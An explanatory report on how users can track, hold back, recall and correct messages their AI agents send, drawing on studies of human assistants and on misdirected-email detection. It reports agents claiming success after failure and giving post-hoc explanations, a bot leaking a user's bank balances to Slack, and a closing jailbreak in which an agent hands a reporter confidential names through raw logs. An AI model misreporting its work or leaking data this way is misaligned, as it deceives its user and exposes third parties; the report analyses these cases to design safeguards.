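A separate part of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to comply. The Commission applies the requirement to text that an agent produces for people to read, but exempts standard editing such as grammar correction. A supplier reading the email would need a detection tool to see the mark.

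### Which sent messages were the agent's?

A label that satisfies the supplier may not help Mary tell which emails her agent sent. The Commission wants agents to identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as authorization and reporting, but that is not the same as marking each item in the Sent folder. If the agent uses Mary's own sign-in, its emails appear among hers under the same name and address.

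Searching for the label's wording would find some of the agent's messages. It would also find Mary's own replies that quote a labeled message, and it would miss any messages the agent sent after the first notice without repeating it. A hidden mark in AI-generated text could reveal that AI produced the words, but not who sent them, because Mary might have pasted them from a chatbot and sent them herself.

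Microsoft lets people use its Copilot Chat assistant to draft messages in shared and delegated mailboxes, though not yet to send them. The conversation history stays with the person who used Copilot. If Rob uses Copilot to draft a reply in Mary's mailbox and then sends it on her behalf, the recipient sees both Rob's name and Mary's. Mary can't open Rob's Copilot conversation to find out how much of the text he wrote.

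The agent's app can tell the agent's messages from the user's if it saves an identifier for each one the agent sends. Email already has a suitable field, Message-ID, which Resnick defines as a unique reference to one version of one message. The app could match its saved IDs against the Sent folder and flag those messages for Mary, whatever sender name the supplier saw. The standard also permits optional header fields, so the app could add one naming the agent where the mail service allows it. Without a saved ID or such a header, Mary has to remember which messages she wrote.

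## Undo-send windows, recall and deletion

When Mary finds a message her agent shouldn't have sent, her options depend on the service and on how long ago it was sent. Mail and chat apps use "undo", "unsend" and "recall" for different operations. An app may hold a message briefly before sending it, try to remove it from the recipient's mailbox afterwards, or delete it from a shared chat. Mary can also leave the message in place and send a correction. Only cancelling the message during a hold ensures that the recipient never sees it.

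### Holding an email before it leaves

Gmail's Undo Send delays a message after the user clicks Send and shows an "Undo" link, which stops the message and reopens it for editing. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists delay settings of 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds. In JMAP's terms, the message is "pending" during the delay and "final" after it. Once the delay ends, Gmail cannot recall the email, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

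Other mail programs also let users undo a send for a short time. Apple's Mail app gives them 10 seconds and lets them set a longer delay. Microsoft says Outlook.com shows an Undo prompt for a length of time the user chooses in the settings. Canary Mail, which makes its own email app, puts the maximum at 30 seconds for both Outlook.com and Apple Mail on a Mac. The consumer group Which? says Outlook's mobile app has no undo-send feature.

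These delays start when a person presses Send, but an agent usually sends through Gmail's programming interface. In Google's reference for that interface, the send method has no parameter for delaying or cancelling a message. Undo Send therefore almost certainly doesn't cover an agent's email, although the reference doesn't address this directly. ITPro Today's *Google's Undo Send feature is better than Outlook Recall Message* explained that phone mail apps had the same problem. The protocols that connected most of them to Gmail and Exchange had no command for withdrawing a message once the app had passed it to the server.

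Users can check whether Gmail's undo-send delay applies to their agent's email by setting the delay to 30 seconds and having the agent write to another address they own. If the email arrives within two or three seconds, the delay doesn't apply.

The agent's maker can build its own delay. The app saves a draft, waits, and calls the send method only when the time is up. The cancel button then has to be in the agent's app, because Gmail has only an ordinary draft and no record that it is due to be sent.

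### Recalling an email from the recipient's mailbox

Recall starts after the message has arrived. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that in Exchange Online, the sender requests a recall in Outlook and the service tries to delete the original from each recipient's mailbox. If the sender chose to replace the message, Outlook then sends the new version as ordinary mail. The sender also receives an email linking to a report on the recall. Mary should read that report before assuming that the message is gone.

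An earlier version of recall relied on the Outlook program rather than the server and succeeded only about half the time, according to Microsoft (2023). The cloud version removes some of the old restrictions, but administrators can switch it off. They also decide whether it deletes messages that recipients have already read. If it does, a colleague may remember details from a message that is no longer in her mailbox.

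Recall is least dependable when the recipient is outside the user's organization, which is also when the user would most want it to work. Office Watch's *How to recall an email message in Outlook* explains that the result depends on the recipient's email software and that recall works better within one organization. If an agent has emailed a supplier at another company, the user should plan to send a correction.

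### Deleting a message from a chat

A chat service controls the copies that both people see, so it can remove a message more reliably than a mail service can. The recipient may still have read the message before it was removed, perhaps in a notification on a locked phone.

Senders can unsend an iMessage for up to two minutes after sending it. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, this removes the message from the recipient's device and leaves a note in both people's conversations. If the recipient's software is too old, the original stays, and the sender gets a warning that the recipient may still see it. Senders can't unsend SMS, MMS or RCS texts. ChatGPT's plugin for Apple's Messages app sends SMS and RCS texts as well as iMessages, so whether Mary can withdraw a text depends partly on which phone the recipient owns.

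WhatsApp gives senders much more time to delete a message. It extended the limit to a little over two days in August 2022, according to iDownloadBlog's *WhatsApp now lets you delete a message after two days*, and Meta's *Revoke messages webhook reference*, updated in December 2025, still refers to two days. The recipient sees "This message was deleted" in place of the text. When WhatsApp introduced deletion, Fortune (2017) noted that the recipient might read the message before it was deleted and that the app didn't notify the sender if a deletion failed.

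Slack lets users unsend a message or delete it. Slack's *Edit or delete messages* describes an "unsend" shortcut that returns a message to the typing box within 15 seconds of sending. It works only on a desktop computer, and only if the user has stayed in the conversation and typed nothing else. Deletion doesn't have these conditions. Members can delete any message they have sent unless the workspace's owners restrict this. If an agent posted under a bot's name rather than Mary's, she may need an administrator to delete the post for her.

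Slack's deletions are permanent. A user who deletes a post in a hurry may also destroy the best evidence of what their agent told people. The agent's app should save the text in its own record before deleting a message, then add the time of the deletion.

### Sending a correction

Some chat services let the sender edit a message after sending it. iMessage allows up to five edits within 15 minutes, and both people can open the earlier versions. A recipient with older software gets a new message beginning "Edited to" instead. WhatsApp also allows edits for 15 minutes and marks the message as edited, but it doesn't show earlier versions, according to Meta's *Now You Can Edit Your WhatsApp Messages* (2023).

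The missing history matters when the agent got a price or a date wrong. If a supplier reads "$4.20 a unit" just after noon and finds "$4.80" an hour later, she can't confirm from the chat what she first read. Sending a correction as a new message is clearer: "My message at 12:04 gave the wrong price. It should be $4.80, not $4.20."

A follow-up like this works on every service and can be sent at any time. It comes too late if the supplier has already placed an order, and it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential price list to a competitor. Mary should write it herself, or at least read it before it is sent, because the agent that made the mistake may not understand what was wrong.

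The time limits matter a great deal for someone who reviews an agent's messages once a day. Suppose the agent sends a message at 3 a.m. and Mary sees it at 7:30:

| Service | What the sender can do, and for how long | What Mary can still do at 7:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Cancel within 5–30 seconds, if she sent it from Gmail herself | Send a correction |
| Outlook | Cancel during a short delay, in versions that have one; request a recall if her organization allows it | Try a recall, or send a correction |
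| Apple Mail | Cancel within 10 seconds, or longer if she has changed the setting | Send a correction |
| iMessage | Unsend within 2 minutes; edit within 15 | Send a correction |
| WhatsApp | Edit within 15 minutes; delete within about two days | Delete it, or send a correction |
| Slack | Unsend within 15 seconds; edit or delete later if the workspace permits | Edit or delete it, or send a correction |

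### Why a short delay does little for an agent's user

A delay is useful only if someone notices the fault in the message before the delay ends. When an agent sends under standing approval while its user is asleep or busy, nobody checks the message, so it goes out unchanged when the 30-second delay ends.

Gmail designed Undo Send for messages that people write themselves. Leggett (2009), in *New in Labs*, introduced the feature after emailing the wrong Larry. He theorized that five seconds would be enough to catch most such mistakes. That is plausible for someone who has just typed the address and the text, because they already know what they meant to write. Leggett also mentioned messages he regretted the morning after, which Undo Send could not take back.

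Mary didn't type her agent's message, so she has to read it before she can object to it. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, analyzed 187 million emails between 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users who wrote to each other regularly. The median reply was 43 words and the mean was 153. At an assumed 240 words a minute, replies of those lengths take about 11 and 38 seconds to read. Even if Mary starts reading immediately, a 30-second delay is too short for her to read a reply of mean length, let alone check its facts.

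The argument is weaker when the agent asks for approval first. A user who clicks "Allow" and then sees the wrong name in the address line is in much the same position as Leggett, and a few seconds may be enough for her to undo the send.

### Automatic checks, notifications and longer holds

During the delay, software could check the message instead of a person. It could compare the recipient's address with the addresses in the thread, search for an attachment that the text mentions, and check whether the same email has already gone out. These checks work at any hour and take only seconds, so they can run before the agent submits the message, and the undo window adds little. Some faults also can't be detected without a record of what the user wants. A program can find a missing attachment, but it can't detect that Mary never agreed to a discount unless she has recorded her limits somewhere.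 The AI judges that Advani tested did little better than guessing, which is a reason not to rely on a second model to fill that gap.

The product can also notify the user as soon as the agent queues a message, showing the full text and a cancel button. The undo window is the only delay, but the notifications interrupt the user, who may silence them, especially at night.

The app could instead hold each message until Mary opens the list of waiting messages, then send it ten minutes later unless she cancels it. Unlike an approval prompt, this design sends the message if she does nothing after opening the list. However long she has been away, she gets a chance to read every message before it is sent, though she may not read them all.

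The drawback is that some messages will be very late. If Mary goes on vacation for a week, her messages wait until she returns, unless the app has a fallback such as passing the queue to a colleague. Held messages also go out of date. An offer of Thursday at ten may no longer be good by the time the agent sends it, and the supplier may have written again to withdraw the question. The agent should therefore reread the thread and check the calendar before it releases anything.

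### A wrong price at 3 a.m. and at noon

Reply times give a rough comparison of these choices. Suppose Mary's agent accepts a price she never agreed to, queues the reply and notifies her phone. She sleeps from eleven to seven and checks the agent's messages at 7:30. The supplier is in the same time zone and starts work at nine.

The estimate for the noon message assumes that Mary reacts to the notification as fast as the people studied by Kooti and colleagues replied to email. Their most common reply time was two minutes, and 33.5% of replies came within 15 minutes, half within 47 minutes, two-thirds within 164 minutes and more than 90% within a day. The paper gives no figure for two hours, but interpolating on a logarithmic scale between 47 and 164 minutes gives about 62%.

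| Hold | Queued at 3 a.m. | Queued at noon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Leaves at 3:00; Mary is asleep | Leaves at 12:00; Mary almost never reacts in time |
| 10 minutes | Leaves at 3:10; Mary is asleep | Leaves at 12:10; Mary reacts in time in a third of cases at most |
| 2 hours | Leaves at 5:00; Mary is asleep | Leaves at 2 p.m.; Mary reacts in time in about 62% of cases |
| Until Mary looks, plus 10 minutes | Leaves at 7:40; Mary can stop it | Leaves 10 minutes after she next looks; Mary can stop it |

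The noon figures are approximate. Reply times include the time spent writing, so Mary might notice a fault earlier than the table shows. On the other hand, they leave out every email that people never answered, and a routine notification from an agent is easy to ignore. Replies were also faster from phones, with a median of 28 minutes, compared with 62 from desktop computers. Finally, the table assumes that Mary recognizes the fault whenever she looks.

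At night, all three fixed windows, even the two-hour one, expire before Mary looks at the message. Holding the message until she looks does no harm here, because it still reaches the supplier more than an hour before the supplier starts work. But if the supplier is eight hours ahead, 3 a.m. for Mary is 11 a.m. for the supplier, and a reply that could have arrived before lunch arrives at 3:40 p.m.

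At noon, a longer window gives Mary a better chance of stopping a faulty message but delays every correct one. Suppose one message in 50 contains a fault and each message waits out the full window. With a ten-minute window, the 50 messages wait a little over eight hours in total, and Mary has at most a one-in-three chance of stopping the faulty one, which means at least 25 hours of waiting for each fault she stops. With a two-hour window, the total is 100 hours and her chance is about 62%, or roughly 160 hours of waiting per fault stopped. Letting Mary release messages early would reduce the waiting in both cases.

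Recipients would hardly notice the ten-minute delay, since two-thirds of the replies in the Yahoo data took longer than 15 minutes. A two-hour delay would make Mary's agent slower than most people.

Sending at once and correcting later also has a drawback. If the message leaves at noon and Mary first looks at 12:47, there is an even chance that the supplier has already replied, assuming the supplier replies at all and is as quick as the Yahoo users. Mary may then be correcting a deal that the supplier has begun to act on.

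The app can use different delays for different messages. ITPro Today suggested delaying only messages to particular people, and an agent's app could also set the delay by content and the recipient's local time. It could send "yes, Thursday at ten" immediately if the user dictated it, but hold any message that contains a price until the user has reviewed it. If the price is going to a supplier who is asleep, it can wait until morning without inconveniencing either of them.

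## How executive assistants report the letters and email they send

Executive assistants answered mail in their employers' names long before software could. In a survey by the International Association of Administrative Professionals and the ePolicy Institute, reported in The Vindicator, 59% of administrative professionals said they wrote replies under an executive's name. An assistant can add "p.p." or a second name to show the recipient who signed. The employer also needs to know what the assistant wrote, preferably without reading every letter first.

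### Copies, notes and daily meetings

In offices that worked on paper, a typist could make an extra carbon copy of each outgoing letter and file it by date. Records managers call this a chronological file, or a reading file if staff pass it around to keep up with the office's correspondence. Ordinary files group letters by subject or correspondent, so Mary has to know that a letter exists before she can look for it. In a reading file, she can start at Monday morning and read forward until she finds Rob's letter to a supplier she has never heard of. This only works if every letter goes into the file, and the file doesn't record why Rob wrote them.

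In *Working Together Inside an Emailbox*, Muller and Gruen (2005) interviewed 16 assistants to senior managers at a large technology company, all of whom had access to their manager's main mailbox. Nine said that they and their managers copied each other on outgoing email, sometimes with a blind copy (bcc), which the other recipients can't see. Five often checked the Sent folder to see what their manager had answered. The assistants disliked both methods because looking in another folder took extra steps and managers sometimes forgot to add the copy. The study is better evidence of how assistants kept up with managers than of how closely managers read their assistants' mail.

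Mary gets the full text from copies but has to work out which messages matter. Four of the assistants typed notes into incoming emails, where the manager would see them. Muller and Gruen give the example of a long invitation with a few words added at the top, saying that the sender wants a talk, the manager will be in Denver that week, and the assistant has declined. The manager can learn the request, the reason and the answer in seconds, but she has to open the reply to check how politely the assistant declined.

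Some managers and assistants went through the mail together. *A Collaborative Assistant for Email*, a 1999 study by Gruen, Sidner and colleagues, reports that high-level executives at a large American technology company commonly had their assistants print out the email and bring it to a daily meeting. At the meeting, the executives asked questions, dictated replies, and reviewed, changed and approved letters the assistant had prepared. Five of the 16 assistants Muller and Gruen studied also held daily "mail sessions" with their managers, by phone if the manager was traveling. The sessions let assistants save up small questions instead of interrupting the manager with each one.

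Rob can instead write Mary an end-of-day note that lists what he sent, what he put off and what he needs her to decide. She can read it on the train home, but she can't question him on the spot.

Assistants also used folders to separate decisions from information. One kept a "For-Action" folder for items the manager had to act on or decide, and an "FYI" folder for items she would want to know about. The same split suits outgoing mail, with letters Rob has already sent under "FYI" and letters he is holding back under "For-Action".

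Sharing a mailbox can also make messages harder to find. Staff at a museum in Muller and Gruen's study moved emails into their own inboxes so that no one would answer them twice, but then nobody else could find them. If the person who had moved an email fell ill, it could stay lost until they came back. An agent that archives every email it answers could cause Mary the same trouble, so it should leave answered mail in view until she has reviewed the reply.

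### Agreeing what may go out unseen

If Mary approves every letter Rob writes, she still has to read them all. They can instead agree on the kinds of letter he may send without showing her. For example, he might confirm meeting times and acknowledge documents on his own, but show her any letter that mentions money or refuses a request.

*Intelligent Assistants* (Dhiman, Wächter and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of human assistants in offices, hospitals and schools. In most of the studies, assistants worked alongside the person they served. In the others, they stood in for someone who was unavailable, with partial or full authority for a short time or a specific task. A classroom assistant, for example, takes over when the teacher has to leave the room. Standing approval puts an AI agent in a similar position, but it can last until the user remembers to revoke it, so an expiry date would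 bring it closer to the human practice.

Even with agreed rules, an assistant has to judge what can't wait for the daily meeting. For *Administrative Assistants as Interruption Mediators*, Dabbish and Baker (2003) interviewed assistants publicly recognized for their skill about when they let an interruption through to the person they support. They turned the answers into if-then rules to guide designers of automated systems. Assistants make the same judgment when they report sent mail. Rob can leave a confirmed lunch for the evening note, but he should interrupt Mary if a supplier is about to act on a wrong price.

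*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes software that builds up such rules from the user's answers. In the paper's worked example, a user named Lee is scheduling seminar speakers. He approves a plan, then four emails, one per speaker, and reads the first draft carefully. When a speaker later asks about Zoom, the system leaves the question to Lee, who types "Zoom is allowed." If another speaker asks, the system can answer without consulting him. Lee tries all this in a simulation, so he sees how the system handles awkward cases before it writes to real people.

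The risk is that the agent turns a single answer into a general rule. Lee might have meant that only one speaker could use Zoom, because she was abroad. A human assistant would probably ask before offering Zoom to everyone. Mary should therefore be able to read the rules her agent has saved, as well as the messages it sent under them.

### What mailbox owners shared and what they checked

Reporting correspondence depends on the rest of an assistant's job. In *Assistance*, Erickson, Danis and colleagues (2008) studied administrative assistants together with their principals and managers, and modeled the work and the skills it takes. They noted that researchers had paid almost no attention to this very typical form of assistance. The activities Dhiman and colleagues take from the study include skimming email, blocking out time for events, keeping track of what is going on and consolidating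 information for the principal. An assistant who does all this knows why the occasional letter deserves the principal's attention.

*EmailValet* (Kokkalis, Köhn and colleagues, 2013) tested whether remote assistants without that background could still help. The study began with an online survey that asked 585 US residents what email they would let a stranger see. Of these, 38.1% would share nothing, 35.4% would share only a few messages picked by hand, about a quarter would accept automatic sharing rules, and 4.1% would share the whole inbox. In the survey and 48 interviews, most people wanted the system to filter out personal email, financial information and passwords. They also wanted more monitoring when an assistant could do more, such as write replies or archive mail.

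The researchers then built an email program that gave assistants limited access, much as a valet key lets a parking attendant drive a car without opening the trunk. By default, an assistant saw only the 100 most recent messages and couldn't search the mailbox. The owner could write rules to share or block particular kinds of mail. Assistants read the messages and turned requests in them into tasks on the owner's to-do list, but they couldn't delete anything. The owner could check on them in three places:

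- Icons in the inbox showed which messages an assistant had viewed.
- Each message displayed a list of the assistant's actions on it.
- A complete log listed every action in order of time.

Twenty-eight students used the program for a week with three assistants hired online at $8 an hour. Sixteen took part consistently enough to measure the effect. They completed 58.4% of their email tasks when they could see the assistants' lists, 29.3% when they made their own lists, and 26.3% with no list.

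Owners shared far more than the survey would suggest. Only two picked out individual emails. Most shared everything or used filters, and those who blocked mail for privacy typically excluded passwords, banking and intimate contacts. One woman at first withheld her boyfriend's emails, then shared them when she realized they contained things he wanted her to do. Eighteen of the 28 owners felt somewhat uncomfortable at the start. By the end, 11 of the 28 felt more comfortable and nobody felt less comfortable. Unlike the survey respondents, the students had volunteered for a study that involved sharing their mail, but Kokkalis and colleagues still regard the change as a major shift.

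The owners rarely used the icons, lists and log. Kokkalis and colleagues had expected the log to be used rarely. They compared it to a security camera, which deters abuse and reassures people even if nobody watches the footage. They concluded that the features had worked as a "security blanket".

The owners had little reason to read the log, because they could decline a bad task with one click. These assistants didn't send email. If they had been able to accept a price from a supplier, an unread log would have been a much more serious problem. A log also deters only someone who minds being caught, so an AI agent may not behave any better for having one.

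### The duty to keep the principal informed

A human assistant who acts for an employer also has a legal duty to pass on information. Section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US agency law, requires a human agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent has reason to know the principal would want, or that are material to the agent's duties. The principal can narrow the duty, for example by telling Rob not to report routine confirmations. Rob also needn't pass on a fact if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else.

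Rob's duty is to tell Mary facts, so sending her a copy of every letter may not satisfy it. If he sends her 80 copies and accepts a price increase in one of them, she has the information, but he has arguably not made a reasonable effort to tell her. He may also have to report what happens after he sends a letter, such as a supplier's objection. This matters to Mary because the law often treats a principal as knowing what her agent knows about the business he handles for her. If the supplier tells Rob that the parts will be late, she may not be able to claim that she didn't know.

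Mary's AI agent owes her no such duty. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which examines AI agents using agency law, points out that the common-law definition of agency is stricter than the one economists use. A developer can still use section 8.11 as a design standard and have the product report what the user would want to know, including bounced messages and complaints.

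### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A good assistant learns what the employer wants. In the EmailValet trial, owners accepted 62.1% of the assistants' tasks on the first day and 84.8% on the last, probably because they had given feedback and the assistants had come to know them. After an owner declined a task, one assistant asked whether to keep making tasks from that sender's email. An AI agent can save corrections too, but *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that fluent interaction doesn't establish shared understanding, and that users must also learn when to rely on an assistant and when to intervene. Fluency makes this harder to learn, because a new human assistant's letters may be hesitant or clumsy, which prompts the employer to read them closely, while an agent's emails can be polished from the start.

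An assistant can also feel embarrassed, which may make him stop before sending something awkward. The evidence from EmailValet on how much this helps is mixed. One assistant felt she was invading her clients' privacy when she read their family email, but she kept reading because it was her job. Embarrassment can also tempt a person to hide a mistake. An AI agent may still report success after a failure, as Advani's tests showed, even though it has no job to lose. Whether her assistant is a person or an AI agent, Mary needs a record that doesn't depend on what the assistant tells her.

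If a letter puzzles Mary, she can ask Rob why he wrote it, and he can answer from memory, though he may misremember. An AI agent asked why it sent an email generates a new explanation, which may sound reasonable without describing what led to the email. When the agent sends an email, the app should therefore save the user's instruction, the message the agent was answering and any saved rule it applied. Gruen and colleagues built an early version of this into their 1999 prototype, which kept a history arranged by the user's goals. A user back from lunch could ask "What were we doing?" and hear a summary.

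The largest difference between a human assistant and an agent is speed. Half of the assistants Muller and Gruen studied had managers who received more than 100 messages on a typical day. If an agent answered 100 of them at 153 words each, the mean length in the Yahoo data, Mary would need over an hour to read the replies at 240 words a minute. Rob's slower pace also limits the damage from a misunderstanding. He might send three letters with the wrong delivery date before the daily meeting, while an agent told to answer everyone still waiting could send forty in a few minutes. For a batch like that, the app could send two or three messages and hold the rest until Mary has read the ones it sent.

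Researchers know little about whether people supervise software as they would a person. In the 1990s, Gruen and colleagues asked users to pretend that a human helper was a computer, and the users gave narrower commands and said less about their goals. People now give AI agents much broader instructions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that studies have rarely compared trust in an AI agent with trust in a human worker doing the same task. Many users are also new to delegating. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) classed its 20 participants as beginners at deciding how much control to give an agent that can send email, although they all knew ChatGPT.

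### Which practices carry over

| Practice | How it could work with an AI agent | What still depends on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reading file | The app saves every sent message by date, across all channels | Someone has to read it |
| Blind copy | The app copies the user automatically and never forgets | The user has to cope with the volume |
| Note on the incoming message | The agent writes one line on what the sender asked and what it answered | The user has to check important notes against the sent text |
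| Daily mail session or end-of-day note | The app presents the day's messages at a fixed time | Only a human assistant can explain a choice from memory |
| Decision folder | The app holds messages that need an answer from the user | Someone has to recognize an unusual case |
| Rules on what may go out unseen | The app blocks any message outside the rules | The user has to write the rules and revise them |

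Blind copies are worth setting up mainly for email that doesn't reach Mary's own Sent folder.

Unlike EmailValet's log, the mail session doesn't rely on the manager deciding to look, so it may be the most valuable practice to copy.

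## Messages sent to the wrong recipient

An agent misdirects a message when it sends it to someone the user didn't want to receive it. This can happen in several ways, some of them hard to spot in a list of sent messages:

| Fault | Example | What Mary sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person with a similar name | A contract for Bob Smith goes to Bob Jones | "Bob" in the address line |
| Right person, wrong address | Bob Smith's contract goes to his old work address | The correct name |
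| One person too many | The agent copies a competitor in on a supplier's quote | The correct supplier and an extra name |
| Reply-all | A remark meant for Rob goes to everyone on the thread | The thread's usual list of names |
| Separate messages merged into one | Three rival suppliers get the same email and can see each other's addresses | Three correct addresses |
| Private message in a shared channel | Mary's expenses appear in a team's Slack channel | A familiar channel name |

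Changing the recipient would fix all of these errors, but it wouldn't help if the agent wrote to the right person at the right address and included information that person shouldn't have. If Mary's agent tells a supplier what she pays one of its competitors, the address line looks normal, so she has to read the message to find the mistake.

People also misdirect email when no agent is involved. In August 2023, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said organizations had reported nearly a thousand failures to use bcc correctly since 2019. That figure excludes other kinds of mistakes and unreported cases.

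The harm can be severe. In December 2023, the ICO fined the UK's Ministry of Defence £350,000 over emails to Afghans eligible for evacuation after the Taliban took power. In one email, the ministry put everyone in the "To" field, which exposed the details of 245 people. Two recipients replied to the whole list, and one of them gave their location.

### Three lawyers and a bank balance

In July 2026, Xiao Ma reported that ChatGPT had put three competing lawyers on one email. The mistake was putting them on the same email, even if all three addresses were correct and Ma wanted to contact all three people. Anyone in the "To" or "Cc" line can see the others there, so each lawyer could have learned who the rivals were. A lawyer who used reply-all would also have sent the answer to two competitors.

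In October, the tech founder and investor Shane Mac wrote that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack, under his name. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes his exchange with the agent, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. The post was a "monthly financial audit" that itemized Mac's spending, including card payments and drains for a septic tank at his home gym project. When Mac complained that it was in the company's executive channel, the bot replied that it was "checking Exec Team now and deleting it if it's still up".

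Business Insider blamed the mistake on a channel with a similar name. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reported that the leak came after agents had shared one cloud computer. Both explanations could be true. SpaceXAI promotes using several bots at once and describes a "chief of staff" bot that manages specialists for areas such as expenses and the inbox (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Grok Bot*). If bots that share a computer also share its logins, a bot that needs only the bank account can also post to Slack, and confusing two channel names then causes a leak instead of an error message.

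### How an agent turns a name into an address

Users usually give an agent a name, but an email tool needs an address. When Mary types "send Bob the contract", the agent has to find out which Bob she means and where he receives email. It can look in several places, and each can mislead it:

- Mary's contacts may list two Bobs, or two addresses for the same Bob with no sign of which is current.
- A search of her mailbox may put the Bob who wrote most recently at the top, even if the contract is for another one.
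- A thread may include people whom someone else added after Mary last read it.
- A group address looks like one recipient but can deliver the message to dozens of people.
- An address in an incoming email or on a web page may belong to an attacker.

The agent can also skip the search and guess the address. If Mary's colleagues at one company all have addresses in the form firstname.lastname, the model can easily produce "bob.smith" for a new contact there. The email will probably bounce if nobody has that address, and Mary can find out, but if it belongs to another Bob Smith, the email arrives and she gets no warning.

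Agents can learn from past tasks to look up addresses. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026) had an agent review its completed tasks and write rules for later ones. One rule was to find calendar attendees' addresses in the Contacts app before emailing them. The researchers tested the method on Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps, using GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. With the rules, the agent's success rate on multi-step tasks rose from 43.1% to 51.4%. The test didn't count wrong recipients separately, so the effect on addressing errors is unknown.

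The agent learned its rules in simulated worlds with one set of contacts and was tested in worlds with another. A rule such as "look in Contacts first" works in both, but it doesn't help the agent choose between two Bobs. For that, the agent needs Mary's history with each of them or an answer from her. Answering "Bob Smith or Bob Jones?" takes her a few seconds and is much less trouble than sending a contract to the wrong company.

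Even with the right addresses, the agent has to decide how many messages to send. If Mary says "ask these three suppliers for a quote", it can call the send tool three times with one address each, or once with all three. Both fit the wording of her request, and the single call takes fewer steps. An app could prevent the shared email by sending a separate one to each outside organization unless the user asks for a group message. Under that rule, the three lawyers would probably have received separate emails, assuming they worked at different firms.

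In Slack, a program normally identifies a conversation by an ID, a string of letters and digits that means nothing to most people. The agent has to match a name such as "finance" to one of these IDs. If it picks the wrong one, a user who opens the technical details of the call probably won't notice, because the correct ID would look just as unfamiliar. An approval prompt should therefore show the channel's name, whether it is private, and how many people can read it.

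### Software that looks for the odd one out

Researchers began to automate the search for wrong recipients long before agents sent email. Carvalho and Cohen (2007), in *Preventing Information Leaks in Email*, treated an unintended recipient as an outlier, someone who doesn't fit the message or the other people on it. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the sender's old email to learn what the sender usually writes to each contact, how often they correspond, and which contacts appear together.
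2. Compare a new message with this history, and score each recipient on how well they fit the text and the other recipients.
3. Combine the scores, using weights learned from examples that contain a known mistake.
4. Rank the recipients and warn the sender about the one who fits worst.

Real examples of misdirected email are scarce because people rarely label them. Carvalho and Cohen therefore took real Enron emails, which became public after the energy company collapsed, and added recipients who didn't belong, imitating slips such as choosing a contact with a similar name. Their detection method found the added recipient in almost 82% of test cases. A variation of it also found two real leaks in the Enron emails.

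The 82% figure applies only to messages that contained a mistake. In ordinary use, nearly all messages go to the right people, so false alarms matter just as much. Suppose one message in 1,000 has a wrong recipient, and the software catches 82% of those but also flags 5% of correct messages. It would raise about 50 false alarms per 1,000 messages, or roughly 61 for every mistake caught. Mary would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The 5% and the one in 1,000 are assumptions, but the problem remains for any rare fault.

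Carvalho, Balasubramanyan and Cohen (2009) later tested the idea in *Information Leaks and Suggestions*. They built an extension for the Thunderbird email program, and 26 people used it for four weeks. More than 15%, or about four people, said it had stopped them from sending a message to someone by mistake. That is encouraging for such a short trial, although it relies on reports from a few users.

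Google took a different approach in "Got the wrong Bob?", an experimental Gmail feature. Roth, Ben-David, Deutscher and colleagues (2010) explain it in *Suggesting Friends Using the Implicit Social Graph*. Gmail users seldom sort their contacts into groups, but they create groups whenever they email several people together. The software gives each group a score based on the messages exchanged with it:

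```
score = w × (sum over sent messages of 0.5^(age / h))
          + (sum over received messages of 0.5^(age / h))
```

The half-life, h, is the time after which a message counts half as much. The weight, w, makes messages the user sent count more than those the user received. For example, with a half-life of four weeks and a weight of 2, an email Mary sent today adds 2 points, one she sent four weeks ago adds 1, and one she received eight weeks ago adds 0.25, so the group's score is 3.25.

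To check a message, the software removes one recipient at a time and uses the group scores to predict who usually appears with the others. Suppose Mary addresses an email to Ann, Carl and Bob Jones. Bob Jones has never been on an email with Ann and Carl, but Bob Smith often has. When the software removes Bob Jones, it predicts Bob Smith but not Bob Jones. Because the two names are similar, it asks Mary whether she meant Bob Smith.

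The feature compares each recipient with the others, so it can't check an email addressed only to Bob Jones. Carvalho and Cohen's method can still use the email's text. For example, if Mary has only ever discussed football with Bob Jones, an email to him about a contract would be unusual.

Both methods would struggle with Ma's three lawyers because they look for one person who doesn't belong with the rest, and none of the lawyers belonged with the other two. If Gmail's software removed one, the other two would have no shared history from which to predict a replacement. A simpler check that would work better is to count how many pairs of recipients have ever been on the same thread. If none have, the app can ask whether the user wants to send separate emails. Mary would also get this question whenever she introduced three strangers, but people do that rarely enough that one extra click is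 tolerable.

An agent's messages also become part of the history that the software learns from. If Mary's agent writes to the wrong Bob ten times without her noticing, the wrong Bob starts to look like a regular contact. Google's formula gives recent messages the most weight, so this could happen quickly. An app could prevent this by leaving the agent's messages out of the history until the user has reviewed them.

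Mail services now include simpler warnings. Since 2017, Gmail has been able to warn business users when they reply to someone outside their organization whom they don't regularly contact. Outlook's MailTips can point out external recipients and large groups. These warnings appear in the compose window, which an agent doesn't use when it sends through an API. However, Microsoft Graph lets a program request MailTips for a list of addresses, so the developer of an Outlook agent can have it check them before sending.

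### The right address with the wrong information

Checking the recipient can't catch an agent that tells a legitimate correspondent too much. Semafor's *how i jailbroke an ai agent* describes an agent called Gaskell that emailed a reporter about a tech networking event organized by a team of seven agents. When the reporter asked which other journalists it had contacted, Gaskell refused to say, calling the list confidential. The reporter then asked for the raw logs of its actions, and Gaskell sent them, including the journalists' names and some of their emails. Gaskell had applied its confidentiality rule to a request for the list but not to a file containing the same names.

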